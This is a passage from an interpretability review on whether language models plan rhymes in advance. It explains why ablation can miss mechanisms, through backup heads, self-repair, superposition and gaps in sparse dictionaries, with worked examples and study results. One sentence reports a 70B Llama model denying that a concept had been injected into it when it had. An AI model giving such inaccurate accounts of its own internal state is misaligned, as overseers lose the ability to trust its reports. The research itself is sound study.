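Ma and Rui then looked for the attention heads that carry the rhyme from the last word to the newline in Gemma 3 27B. They patched the heads in layers 27 to 45 one at a time, replacing each head's output at the newline with its output from the other poem. No single head had a measurable effect. Someone who stopped there could have concluded that attention heads in these layers don't carry the rhyme.

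Next, they ranked the heads by how strongly the newline attends to the last word and patched several at once. Patching the top one, two or three heads still had almost no effect. Patching the top five shifted the rhyme 46% of the time, which is 73% of the effect of replacing everything at the newline in the best single layer.

Ma and Rui used a stricter test to isolate the route through these heads. They first replaced only the last word's activations and recorded what each head then sent to the newline. They then inserted those recordings into an otherwise untouched run. With the recordings from the five heads inserted, the model produced the other rhyme 57% of the time, which was 90% of the full effect. Randomly chosen heads had no effect in groups of any size, and neither did heads that attend to the comma.

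Five prompt pairs are too few to estimate the 90% precisely, but the difference from the single-head result is very large. The heads probably carry overlapping information, so changing one leaves enough of the original rhyme in the others. Maar and colleagues found a similar overlap between positions in the same model. When they blocked later tokens from attending to just the last word or just the newline, the model still planned well. It planned poorly only when they blocked both.

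### A replication that moved

One attempt to reproduce the Haiku result produced a false positive. In April, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reported finding the same kind of planning site in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. As in Haiku, the intervention worked at a single token. A correction in July explained that this token was the last one in the prompt. The next word is the rhyme, so the model has nothing left to plan at that point.

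The follow-up, *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), tested four models of up to 2.6 billion parameters at the actual newline. In Gemma 2 2B, injecting the word "around" at the newline made it the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, but did not change the rhyme. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still ends in the original rhyme.

Jacopin then replaced all of the newline's activations, in every layer, with those from a poem that differed only in the last word of the preceding line. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment was large enough to detect a true rate of about 1.4%, so the null result is fairly informative for one position in one model. Jacopin still describes the Haiku mechanism as "not recovered" in these models and declines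 to call it refuted.

### The verdicts side by side

| Study | Models | What counts as a plan | Intervention | Verdict on couplets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Haiku study | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features for a later word that shape the line | Suppress or inject word features, mainly at the newline | Plans, with features found in about half of the poems |
| *Detecting and Characterizing Planning* | Gemma 2 2B | A feature that promotes a later word and shapes the words before it | Subtract word features at earlier positions | No planning |
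| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | A rhyme representation that affects the ending and the words before it | Add a rhyme direction at the last word or newline | Planning in all 23 |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | A representation that causes a later word and a context that suits it | Swap rhyme features at the end of the first line | Some forward planning, little backward planning |
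| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | Rhyme information whose replacement redirects the rhyme | Patch the last word or newline | Planning site at the newline only in Gemma 3 27B |
| Jacopin | 4 models, 0.6B to 2.6B | A rhyme plan stored at the newline | Steer or patch the newline | None recovered |

Read alone, each study supports a different conclusion. The Haiku study suggests that language models choose a rhyme word in advance and write towards it. The Gemma 2 2B study suggests that small models improvise their couplets, while Maar and colleagues suggest that even small models plan them. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning improves with scale but was still rare over longer distances in a 14B model. Ma and Rui's paper suggests that nearly all open models, including one with 70 billion parameters, simply look back at the word they have to rhyme with.

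Much of this disagreement comes from what each group counts as planning. Taken literally, Ma and Rui's definition of a causally active site would also cover the last word of the first line, since patching it redirects the rhyme in most of their models. But they treat that effect as the model reading from its prompt, while Maar and colleagues treat a very similar effect as forward planning. Both groups tested Qwen3 32B, and their measurements agree well. Interventions work at the last word and do almost nothing at the newline. Maar and colleagues still count the model among those that plan, while Ma and Rui find no planning site at the newline.

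Other models that several groups examined help to separate real differences from differences in method:

- **Gemma 3 27B.** Maar and colleagues could steer the rhyme from the newline, and Ma and Rui could change it from there by patching. Ma and Rui also repeated their test with steering vectors and reached 85% to 95% in layers 30 to 40. Two groups and two methods agree on this model, which is the best-supported positive result among the open ones.
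- **Qwen3 14B.** Three groups could change the final rhyme by intervening at or near the end of the first line. Patching the last word in all layers worked 63% of the time and patching the newline 7%. The groups disagree about whether the model prepares the rest of the line for the rhyme, and they tested this differently.
- **Gemma 2 2B.** Two groups found no planned word or no rhyme plan at the newline. Maar and colleagues could steer its rhymes from the last word, and found that its lines led towards them more often than chance. Those findings are compatible if the model carries a sound but no particular word, and carries it on the last word of the first line.

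One conflict over Gemma 2 2B is harder to explain. In an April paper, Jacopin tried to redirect the model's rhymes with steering vectors built from activation differences, much like those Maar and colleagues used. The success rate was below 0.5% for each of 20 rhyme groups. Jacopin's prompts were four-line poems, however, while Maar and colleagues used couplets. When Jacopin later reran the Maar protocol on a few models, steering made Llama 3.2 3B rhyme less often and Gemma 2 2B rhyme more often. This doesn't settle whether steering can redirect Gemma from one rhyme to another.

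The models seem to differ in a way that no choice of definition explains. Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B use rhyme information stored at the newline, while Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B apparently don't, even though the same test has a strong effect at the last word. Size alone can't explain this, because the 9B Gemma model has the mechanism and the 70B Llama model lacks it. Ma and Rui leave open whether the cause is architecture or training. Until the cause is known, a null result at the newline in one family of models is weak evidence about other families. Such a result also doesn't show whether the same model stores plans elsewhere.

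## Backup circuits and the limits of ablation

A network may have more than one way to produce the same output, so it can be using a component even if ablating that component doesn't change the output. For the same reason, ablating every component in turn without changing the output wouldn't show that none of them plans. At least one known planner has some redundancy of this kind. The Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied has more than one way to prune a blocked route.

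### An output that needs A or B

Suppose a chess network plays a certain move if either component A or component B favours it, and both do. If a researcher removes either one, the other is enough to produce the move. The move changes only if the researcher removes both, so ablating each component separately shows no effect, even though the move depends completely on the pair.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, describe such cases with an interaction term. If $E$ is the damage from removing a component or a set of components, then

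$$E(A, B) = E(A) + E(B) + I(A, B).$$

In the chess example, this is $1 = 0 + 0 + 1$, so the interaction accounts for all of the damage. A larger network has an interaction term for every group of two or more components, and single-component ablations reveal none of these terms.

A and B don't both have to be planners. A could be look-ahead and B a heuristic that picks the same move in most positions. Ablating A in those positions wouldn't change the move, so ablation would reveal A's role only in positions where B picks a different move.

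If any one of $k$ components is enough to produce the output, every test that removes fewer than $k$ of them gives a null result. Leela's 360 attention heads form 7.7 million sets of three and about 49 billion sets of five. At a thousand ablations per second, testing every set of five on a single chess position would take about a year and a half. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model by current standards, has 1,024 heads and 9.3 trillion sets of five. The five overlapping rhyme heads in Gemma 3 27B are an example of redundancy on this scale.

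### How researchers found self-repair

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found backup components in GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 144 attention heads. They were studying how it predicts "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They measured its performance by how far the logit for "Mary" exceeded the logit for "John". A logit is the raw score a model gives a word before converting scores into probabilities.

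Three "name mover" heads attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. Wang and colleagues expected the model to fail when they ablated all three, but the margin between the two names fell by only 5%. Other heads had compensated, and the researchers labelled the eight most influential ones "backup name movers". They guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards networks that still work when parts are missing.

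McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. They replaced the output of one whole attention layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts. In one example, ablating layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more to the answer. In the middle layers, changes like this restored about 70% of the lost logit.

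Both studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads on ordinary text, in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. They compared each head's direct effect with the change in the correct word's logit when they ablated the head. The direct effect is the amount that the head's own output adds to that logit, leaving aside anything later components do with that output. If ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has repaired 0.3.

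Many heads in the later layers of all three model families showed self-repair, but it was partial and noisy. For the same head, the repair might be almost absent at one word and more than make up for the loss at another. Rushing and Nanda found this partly reassuring, because partial repair usually leaves enough damage to show that a head matters. But they warned that repair might be complete on some narrow sets of prompts. Studies of planning tend to use narrow sets, such as chess puzzles or rhyming couplets.

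*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) suggests that larger models may repair less of the damage from ablation. The study gave the Mary-and-John task to six Pythia models and ablated enough name-copying heads in each to remove 0.5 logits of direct contribution. In the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, the rest of the network made up for slightly more than the whole loss. In the largest, with 12 billion, the output still lost 0.38 logits. If this holds for other tasks, ablation should give fewer false nulls in large models. However, backup was more spread out in the 12B model, where it took 34 heads to account for the same majority of the positive backup response that a single head provided in the 1B model. None of these studies measured how often planning mechanisms have backups.

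### Three ways the output recovers

The simplest mechanism doesn't need any later component to react. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's overall size. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the network divides by less, which amplifies everything that remains. When no later head or MLP responds, Rushing and Nanda show that the correct word's logit changes by

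$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE,$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the scaling factors before and after the ablation and $\Delta DE$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the original logit is 10 and the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5. If $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit falls by $0.51 - 0.20 = 0.31$. If the ratio is 1.05, it falls by only 0.025, which would look like a null result. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this number as a rough guide.

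In a second mechanism, neurons partly cancel what earlier components have written. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron subtracts $0.7x$ in response, their net effect is $0.3x$. Ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. In Llama-7B, the most active repairing neuron restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The neurons responsible vary between prompts, so researchers can't find them once and switch them off. Some attention heads, known as copy-suppression heads, similarly lower the score of a word that earlier layers already favour.

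In the third mechanism, several components can do the same job, and the later ones do it only if it still needs doing. Rushing and Nanda call this the iterative inference hypothesis and present it as speculative. Under this hypothesis, the current state at each layer is an estimate of the answer, and the layer reduces the remaining error. Ablating the first capable head leaves the error in place, and a later head corrects it. They report as evidence that backup name movers start copying names when they receive the activations that the main name movers normally read. But some other kinds of head, such as those that attend to the previous word, don't seem to have backups.

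Gupta and colleagues separated these contributions in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2. When they ablated its ten most important name-copying heads, the network restored 0.97 logits. Of this, other heads and MLPs supplied 0.51, copy-suppression heads supplied 0.32 by suppressing less, and normalization accounted for most of the rest.

The third mechanism seems the most troublesome for a study of planning. A network might look ahead in its middle layers and use heuristics in later layers to settle whatever is still undecided. The heuristics could then pick the same move even after the look-ahead is ablated.

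### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

The result of an ablation also depends on what researchers replace the component's output with. They can use zeros, the component's average output over some set of inputs, or its output on a different input, which is called resampling. Each choice can make the component seem more or less important than it is.

| Replacement | How it can hide a component's role | How it can exaggerate a component's role |
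|---|---|---|
| Zero | Shrinks the residual stream, so normalization amplifies the rest | Removes a constant that later components rely on |
| Mean | Keeps anything that is the same across the averaged inputs | May be a value that no real input produces |
| Resampling | Keeps anything that the two inputs share | Adds information from the other input that competes with the original |

Zero ablation is the crudest form of ablation. Rushing and Nanda examined a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where only normalization could compensate for the head's removal. Setting the head's output to zero could raise the correct word's logit, even at words where that output had contributed positively to it.

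The effect of mean ablation depends on which inputs are averaged over. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. Averaging over their original sentences would have preserved the information that one name appears twice, which the model needs for the task. Similarly, averaging a head's output over chess puzzles that all reward a sacrifice could preserve whatever part of that output favours sacrifices.

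Resampling uses values that the component actually produces, but a single replacement can be unrepresentative. McGrath and colleagues drew replacements from 15 other prompts because the effect varied so much from prompt to prompt. A component that still matters after all three kinds of ablation is probably important. If all three show no effect, that is weaker evidence that the component is unimportant, because a backup could hide the loss each time.

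### Removing several components at once

The obvious remedy for redundancy is joint ablation. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the GPT-2 Small experiment with the full set of known backups:

| Ablated heads | Fall in margin (originally 2.57) |
|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.28 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 1.30 |

Ablating both groups would reduce the margin by 0.58 if their effects were additive, so the interaction between them accounts for 0.72 of the actual reduction. About half of the margin remained with all eleven heads ablated.

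Joint ablation worked here because earlier research had already identified the heads. Without that knowledge, researchers have to sample sets of components to remove, and Wang and colleagues showed that a sample can be misleading. To check whether their circuit was complete, they removed the same parts from the circuit and the full model and compared the results. Removing random parts or whole classes of heads gave similar results in both, which suggested that the circuit was nearly complete. But when they built sets one component at a time, always adding the one that most increased the discrepancy, some sets produced a gap between the circuit and the model of up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the model's original margin.

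Testing a very large group of heads is not a reliable shortcut for testing the smaller groups inside it, because ablating a whole group can do less damage than ablating part of it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing the outputs of all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small reduced the margin by 3.68, while replacing only the 26 in the known circuit reduced it by 4.75. The other 118 heads help when the circuit is intact and push towards the wrong name when it is missing. A null result for a group of 100 heads therefore doesn't rule out an effect from a smaller group among them. A positive result is also hard to interpret, because large ablations tend to break things that have nothing to do with planning.

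Gong and colleagues avoid testing most of the combinations by starting from a component already known to be important. They remove it, then ablate each remaining head in turn and look for heads that matter more than they did in the intact network. This takes about two tests per head, but it needs a known starting point, which someone with only null results doesn't have.

They also prove that tests on single components can't always supply one. Let $q$ be 1 while the main mechanism works and 0 after its removal, and let $a$ be the activation of a backup. The output is

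$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \left[q + (1 - q)\,a\right]w,$$

where $w$ is the contribution that produces the right answer. While $q = 1$, the bracket equals 1 whatever the value of $a$. Ablating the backup does nothing, and so does changing its activation slightly. A component that plays no part at all can give exactly the same readings. The two differ only when $q = 0$, where the output depends entirely on the backup.

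Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that only a full search over combinations is guaranteed to account for every interaction, and that such a search is intractable for modern models. Hardness theorems for circuit discovery support this conclusion.

### Restoring, freezing and patching

Researchers can also run the test in reverse, starting with an input that doesn't produce the behaviour and restoring one component's activation from an input that does. In the A-or-B case, restoring either component brings back the output, so this test finds both. When the output needs A *and* B, restoring only one is not enough, so the test misses both, but removal finds them because removing either one breaks the output. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends combining removal with restoration.

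The two tests can give very different estimates for the same head. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the activation of one name mover in GPT-2 Small, the margin fell by 0.29. When they restored it in a run on a sentence with unrelated names, the margin rose by 2.58. But most of the heads that detect the repeated name scored low under restoration, though they had ranked highly under removal.

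Even removal and restoration tests together can miss components. Suppose the output needs either both $A_1$ and $A_2$, or $B$. Removing any one of the three changes nothing. Restoring $B$ alone recovers the output, but restoring $A_1$ or $A_2$ alone does not, so the tests find only $B$. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ jointly carry a plan and $B$ is a heuristic, researchers would report a heuristic and no planning. Chen and colleagues assume that each such gate feeds the output directly, which rules out nested cases like this one.

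Researchers can prevent later components from compensating for an ablation by freezing selected ones at the values they had in the intact run. Gupta and colleagues tested this in the smallest Pythia model after removing about 0.80 logits of direct contribution. The margin did not fall at all without freezing, but it fell by 0.73 when they froze the main backup heads and the copy-suppression heads. However, freezing blocks only responses to the ablation. If A and B were both active from the start, B frozen at its original value still produces the output after A is ablated. And if researchers freeze everything downstream, the frozen activations still include the ablated component's effects on them, so a planning component that works through later ones would seem unimportant.

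Measuring direct effects avoids ablation. Researchers calculate how much each component's output adds to the final answer in the intact run, so they can see A and B separately if both write to the output. This method misses dormant backups and anything that acts through other components. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had almost no direct effect, although ablating them did a lot of damage. Much of a plan's influence would probably be indirect too, since in Leela information about a future move passes through several layers before it affects the current move.

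Path patching replaces the information travelling along one route and leaves a component's other connections alone. Wang and colleagues used it to trace their circuit backwards from the output, and Rushing and Nanda suggest it as a less disruptive alternative to ablating whole components. But path patching can miss responses that depend on several routes. In the smallest Pythia model, backup heads contributed more after Gupta and colleagues ablated the name-copying heads completely, but this response almost disappeared when they cut only the direct connections between the two groups. A network also has far more routes than components, so testing every route is even less practical than testing every component.

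Researchers can also ablate a component and then continue training the network. If performance recovers, the network can learn to do the task without that component. But the training may have built a new mechanism, perhaps a new planner, so the recovery is weak evidence of how the original network worked. If performance doesn't recover, the component may be essential, or the training may have been too short.

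### When self-repair helps

Self-repair hides the damage from an ablation at the output, but researchers can often see it elsewhere in the network. If they ablate a component and the answer stays the same while a later head contributes much more, the unchanged answer is misleading. It therefore makes sense to record changes in every later component as well as the final answer.

Gong and colleagues used this response to detect backup heads. After removing the three name movers, they ranked the other 141 heads by how much more important each had become. A documented backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact network. The figure fell to 40% when they removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the response was specific to the name movers. Freezing the eight top-ranked heads reduced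 the margin by a further 0.90 logits, which confirmed that they were repairing the damage.

In a planning study, researchers might ablate a head that seems to carry a future move and find that the network still makes the same choice. If another head then begins to carry information about that move, they have good reason to investigate further. They would still need to rule out a general side effect of the ablation, for instance by holding the normalization factor fixed. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, holding it fixed made the backups easier to identify, raising the 94% to 98%.

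The detector was much weaker where nobody had already mapped the backups. Across twelve tests covering four kinds of mechanism, the average rank correlation between a head's score and the repair it performed was only 0.12. The detector also removes only one further head at a time. If heads A, B and C could each produce the output alone, removing A and then either B or C would still change nothing, so the detector would miss both backups.

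## Distributed and superposed computation

Most of the ablations described above removed whole components, such as attention heads or layers. But a planning mechanism could be spread across many neurons, using a small share of each. If those neurons also take part in unrelated computations, removing any one of them would disturb many computations at once. Neurons in real networks often look mixed in this way. For example, Anthropic (2023) described a neuron in a vision model that responds both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

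### Three features in two dimensions

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A layer with only two numbers stores three features by pointing them 120° apart:

$$w_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right).$$

The layer's activations are the sum of the active features' directions. A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction and replacing any negative result with zero.

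| Active features | Activations | Dot products | After removing negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The reading is exact when one feature is active. When two are active, the later layer can still identify them, but each appears at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel out, and no decoder could distinguish this from the case where none are active.

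Researchers call these unwanted contributions interference. It does little harm if features are rarely active together. When two features share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions, the later layer recovers them incorrectly only if both are active. If they are independent and each is active on 1% of inputs, both are active on 0.01% of inputs.

Large networks can represent many more features, because the number of directions available grows exponentially with the number of dimensions $D$ if the network can tolerate small overlaps. Two random directions have a typical dot product of about $1/\sqrt{D}$, which is 0.01 when $D$ is 10,000. If $k$ features are active, the interference when reading any one feature is about $\sqrt{k/D}$, or 0.1 with 100 active features at that size.

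Features are harder to read when many are active at once. Shi and colleagues report that one fixed linear map needs a width that grows almost as fast as $k^2$ to recover every combination of $k$ active features. A decoder that identifies the few active features on each input needs a width that grows only in proportion to $k$, apart from a logarithmic factor. A network that represented many candidate moves at once might therefore be harder to read with linear probes than one that represented a single line of play.

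### Computing with shared neurons

To plan, a network has to combine features to work out consequences, as well as store them. In the chess puzzle, for example, it might combine "the rook can reach h4" with "the king has no escape" to get "checkmate". This is a logical AND, which equals 1 only if both inputs are 1.

A network can compute the AND of every pair of $m$ features by giving each pair its own neuron, which takes $m(m-1)/2$ neurons. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) prove that far fewer are enough when only a few features are active at a time. They connect each neuron to a random subset of the features and set its threshold so that it fires when at least two of those features are active. Averaging the neurons connected to both A and B then gives an approximate value for "A and B". If A and C are active instead, the average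 stays near zero because only a few of those neurons are also connected to C and fire wrongly.

For a fixed number of active features and a fixed error tolerance, the number of neurons needed grows only as $(\log m)^8$, or roughly as $\sqrt{m}$ if the inputs are themselves in superposition. These results describe very large networks, and the savings may be small at realistic sizes. For a million features, $(\log_2 m)^8$ is about 25 billion, only 20 times smaller than the number of pairs.

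Errors build up if a network does this layer after layer. Hänni and colleagues add layers that clean up the errors and argue that a network of width $d$ can then imitate a logical circuit of width about $d^{1.5}$, as long as few of the circuit's values are active at once. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a network 10,000 neurons wide could imitate a circuit a million wide.

They also show that a wide enough layer with random weights makes every pairwise AND readable by a suitable linear map. A probe that finds "the rook can reach h4 and the king has no escape" may therefore have found a by-product that the network never uses. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many dimensions a random code needs for all the ANDs to be readable, if each AND has its own output neuron. When $\log k$ is small compared with $\log m$, the code needs between 2 and 16 times $k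 \ln m$ dimensions, depending on how one counts errors and sets the thresholds.

### How much planning could fit in a network

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved the first lower bounds on the size of such networks. In its simplest form, their argument is a matter of counting. Suppose that one architecture must be able to compute any ordered list of $m'$ ANDs, and that its parameters determine which list it computes. There are at least $m'!$ such lists, because even a fixed set of ANDs can appear in that many orders. Each list needs its own parameter setting, so the parameters must hold at least $\log_2(m'!)$ bits, which is roughly $m' \log_2 m'$. A network with a fixed number of $n \times n$ layers and a fixed number of bits per parameter holds on the order of $n^2$ bits. Therefore

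$$n = \Omega\left(\sqrt{m' \log m'}\right), \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad m' = O\left(\frac{n^2}{\log n}\right).$$

The bound has the same form if the network may make errors on some inputs. Adler and Shavit also construct a network that computes any such list exactly, for inputs with at most two active features, using about $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$ neurons, so the bound is nearly tight. Storing which of $m'$ features are active takes only about $\log m'$ neurons. Ignoring constants, $n^2/\log_2 n$ is about 7.5 million computed features for a layer with 10,000 neurons, while the same layer could store exponentially many.

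A planning mechanism is a whole circuit of many steps, which Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025), in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, come closer to modelling. They pack many small networks, each $d$ neurons wide, into one large network of width $D$. If at most $z$ of the small networks are active on any input, the number that fit is roughly

$$T_{\max} \approx \frac{D^2}{z^2 d^2},$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. With $D = 10{,}000$ and $d = 100$, a network that gave each circuit its own neurons could hold 100 circuits. By sharing neurons, it could hold 10,000 if only one runs at a time. If ten run at once, the estimate falls back to 100, so sharing gains nothing. The formula applies to their particular construction, but they expect a more general limit too, which is that the circuits can't have more parameters in total than the network that contains them.

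These limits are too loose to rule out planning in a large model. The Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues analyzed has 1.29 million parameters, while Gemma 3 27B has about 27 billion. A transformer can't reuse its layers within a forward pass as the Sokoban network does, so it would need several copies of the mechanism. But a hundred copies of the entire Sokoban network would have less than 0.5% of Gemma's parameter count.

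The counting argument is also weaker for planning than it first appears. It applies to an architecture that must be able to compute *any* list in a huge family, and one particular function can need a much smaller network. The AND of every pair is one such function, so the network that Hänni and colleagues describe can be smaller than Adler and Shavit's bound without contradicting it. A planning algorithm also has a shorter description than a large collection of unrelated heuristics, because it applies the same few steps to each situation. A shortage of capacity may therefore limit a network's heuristics before it limits its planning.

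In their construction, Linsefors and Bushnaq assume that all of a circuit's own activations are zero when it is inactive. If a planning circuit behaved this way, researchers who recorded activations only on inputs where it was inactive would see no sign of it, although its weights would still be there.

### What a dictionary of features leaves out

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders try to undo superposition by learning a dictionary of feature directions. Adler and Shavit cite a study in which Anthropic researchers extracted about 12 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet and thought it quite likely that they were still orders of magnitude short of the full set.

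A dictionary splits the activations $h$ into a part it can reconstruct and an error:

$$h = \hat{h} + \varepsilon.$$

Researchers often report the share of the variance in $h$ that $\hat{h}$ explains, but $\varepsilon$ can matter even when that share is high. Suppose $h$ has 1,000 dimensions with equal variance, and one of them carries a plan. The plan then accounts for 0.1% of the variance, so a dictionary that explains 99.9% could miss it completely.

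Researchers can measure how much of what the network *uses* is missing from $\hat{h}$ by running the network on $\hat{h}$ instead of $h$ and checking how much worse its predictions become. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a single layer usually reduced a language model's performance to that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Tracing a circuit requires dictionaries in several layers, which could make the predictions even worse.

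Leo Gao largely agreed, and added that a common way of scoring autoencoders gives misleadingly high numbers. The score compares the rise in a model's loss (its average prediction error) from using the autoencoder with the rise from setting the activations to zero. If the loss is normally 2.0, but 2.4 with the autoencoder and 10 with zeros, the autoencoder has "recovered" 95% of the loss, even though a rise from 2.0 to 2.4 makes a language model much worse.

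In 2026, Anthropic's researchers gave a lower figure, writing that the J-lens, a tool for reading internal activity as words, accounted for less than a tenth of the activity inside Claude. Pranav Viswanath split concept vectors in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model into the part that the J-lens covers and the part that it doesn't, then injected each separately. The part outside the lens also had causal effects, even though the model denied that anyone had injected it. Activity that the J-lens doesn't cover can therefore influence what a model does.

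Transcoders have another gap, because they replace the MLPs but not the attention heads. Researchers who trace circuits with them usually hold the attention patterns fixed at their original values. The resulting diagram shows what information moved between positions, but not why the heads moved it. In Leela, one attention weight in head L12H12 carries information from the square of a future move back to the square of the present one. A diagram that took this weight as given would omit the computation that selected the future square, which is probably the part that matters most to someone looking for planning.

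Good scores also don't guarantee that a dictionary contains the network's own features. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

### Accounting for all the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights instead of the activations. Researchers write a network's weights as a sum of components,

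$$W = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_C,$$

and train the components so that each is simple and only a few are needed on any one input. Because the components add up to the original weights, the method can include attention as well as the MLPs, and it can't overlook a circuit's weights just because the circuit happens to be idle.

However, components can add up to the network's full weights without explaining how it works. Listing every weight as its own component would satisfy the equation but explain nothing. The explanation depends on how the weights are divided into components, and researchers choose that division by testing which components the network needs on a sample of inputs. If the network never plans on those inputs, the tests provide no evidence about which weights belong to a planner. A component with a backup can also look unnecessary, as in ordinary ablation.

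Researchers have so far fully explained only very small trained networks. Shi and colleagues describe a dispute over a network with 50 neurons. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained it to apply a simple non-linear function to each of 100 inputs. It did better than a network that handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the rest, so they concluded that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) found that the training target accidentally mixed the inputs together, and that the network's advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing.

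Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained a version without the mixing to minimize the fourth power of its errors instead of the square, and it did learn to share neurons. Each input used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs. When they moved one input's activation pattern onto another input's neurons, the network's strongest output switched to the second input in every pair they tried. They also replaced the trained weights with a pattern specified by three numbers, and the loss stayed within a factor of 1.13 of the original. This explains the network almost completely, but the network has only one layer.

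### Evidence that networks are tidier than feared

All of this matters less if large networks make little use of superposition. Nick Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that researchers misread the early evidence for it. Cammarata helped find the original example, in a vision model that seemed to store a car feature in a combination of unrelated dog neurons for later neurons to retrieve. On re-examination, no later neuron read that combination. Almost none of the neurons in the model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data.

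Cammarata thinks that most neurons that still look mixed started with one idea and expanded to related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself". Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. They suggest that about 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, while 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as a single job.

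*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion by looking at what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model responds to questions about two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel, but in both cases it promotes the word "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

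Other measurements suggest that few neurons matter at any one moment. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and that about 100 neurons can control whether a verb agrees with its subject. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested a Qwen model that sends each token to a few groups of neurons, called experts. When they kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, the model's loss rose by 2.9%.

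The trend with size is less encouraging. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest still needs about twenty times as many per token because it has so many more neurons. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that results of this kind depend on the prompts used, while the worrying behaviour appears in unfamiliar situations.

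If these findings hold up, they should make researchers less likely to miss planning, because a planner built from readable neurons is easier to recognize than one built from entangled representations. They fall well short of showing that there is no planner. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million MLP neurons, or 3.3 million poles, so the 2% to 4% that nobody yet understands amounts to between 65,000 and 130,000 poles. If about 100 neurons can control verb agreement, those poles leave a lot of room for a planner. A small rise in average loss could also hide a large effect on the few tokens where planning matters.

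### Running only the part that people understand

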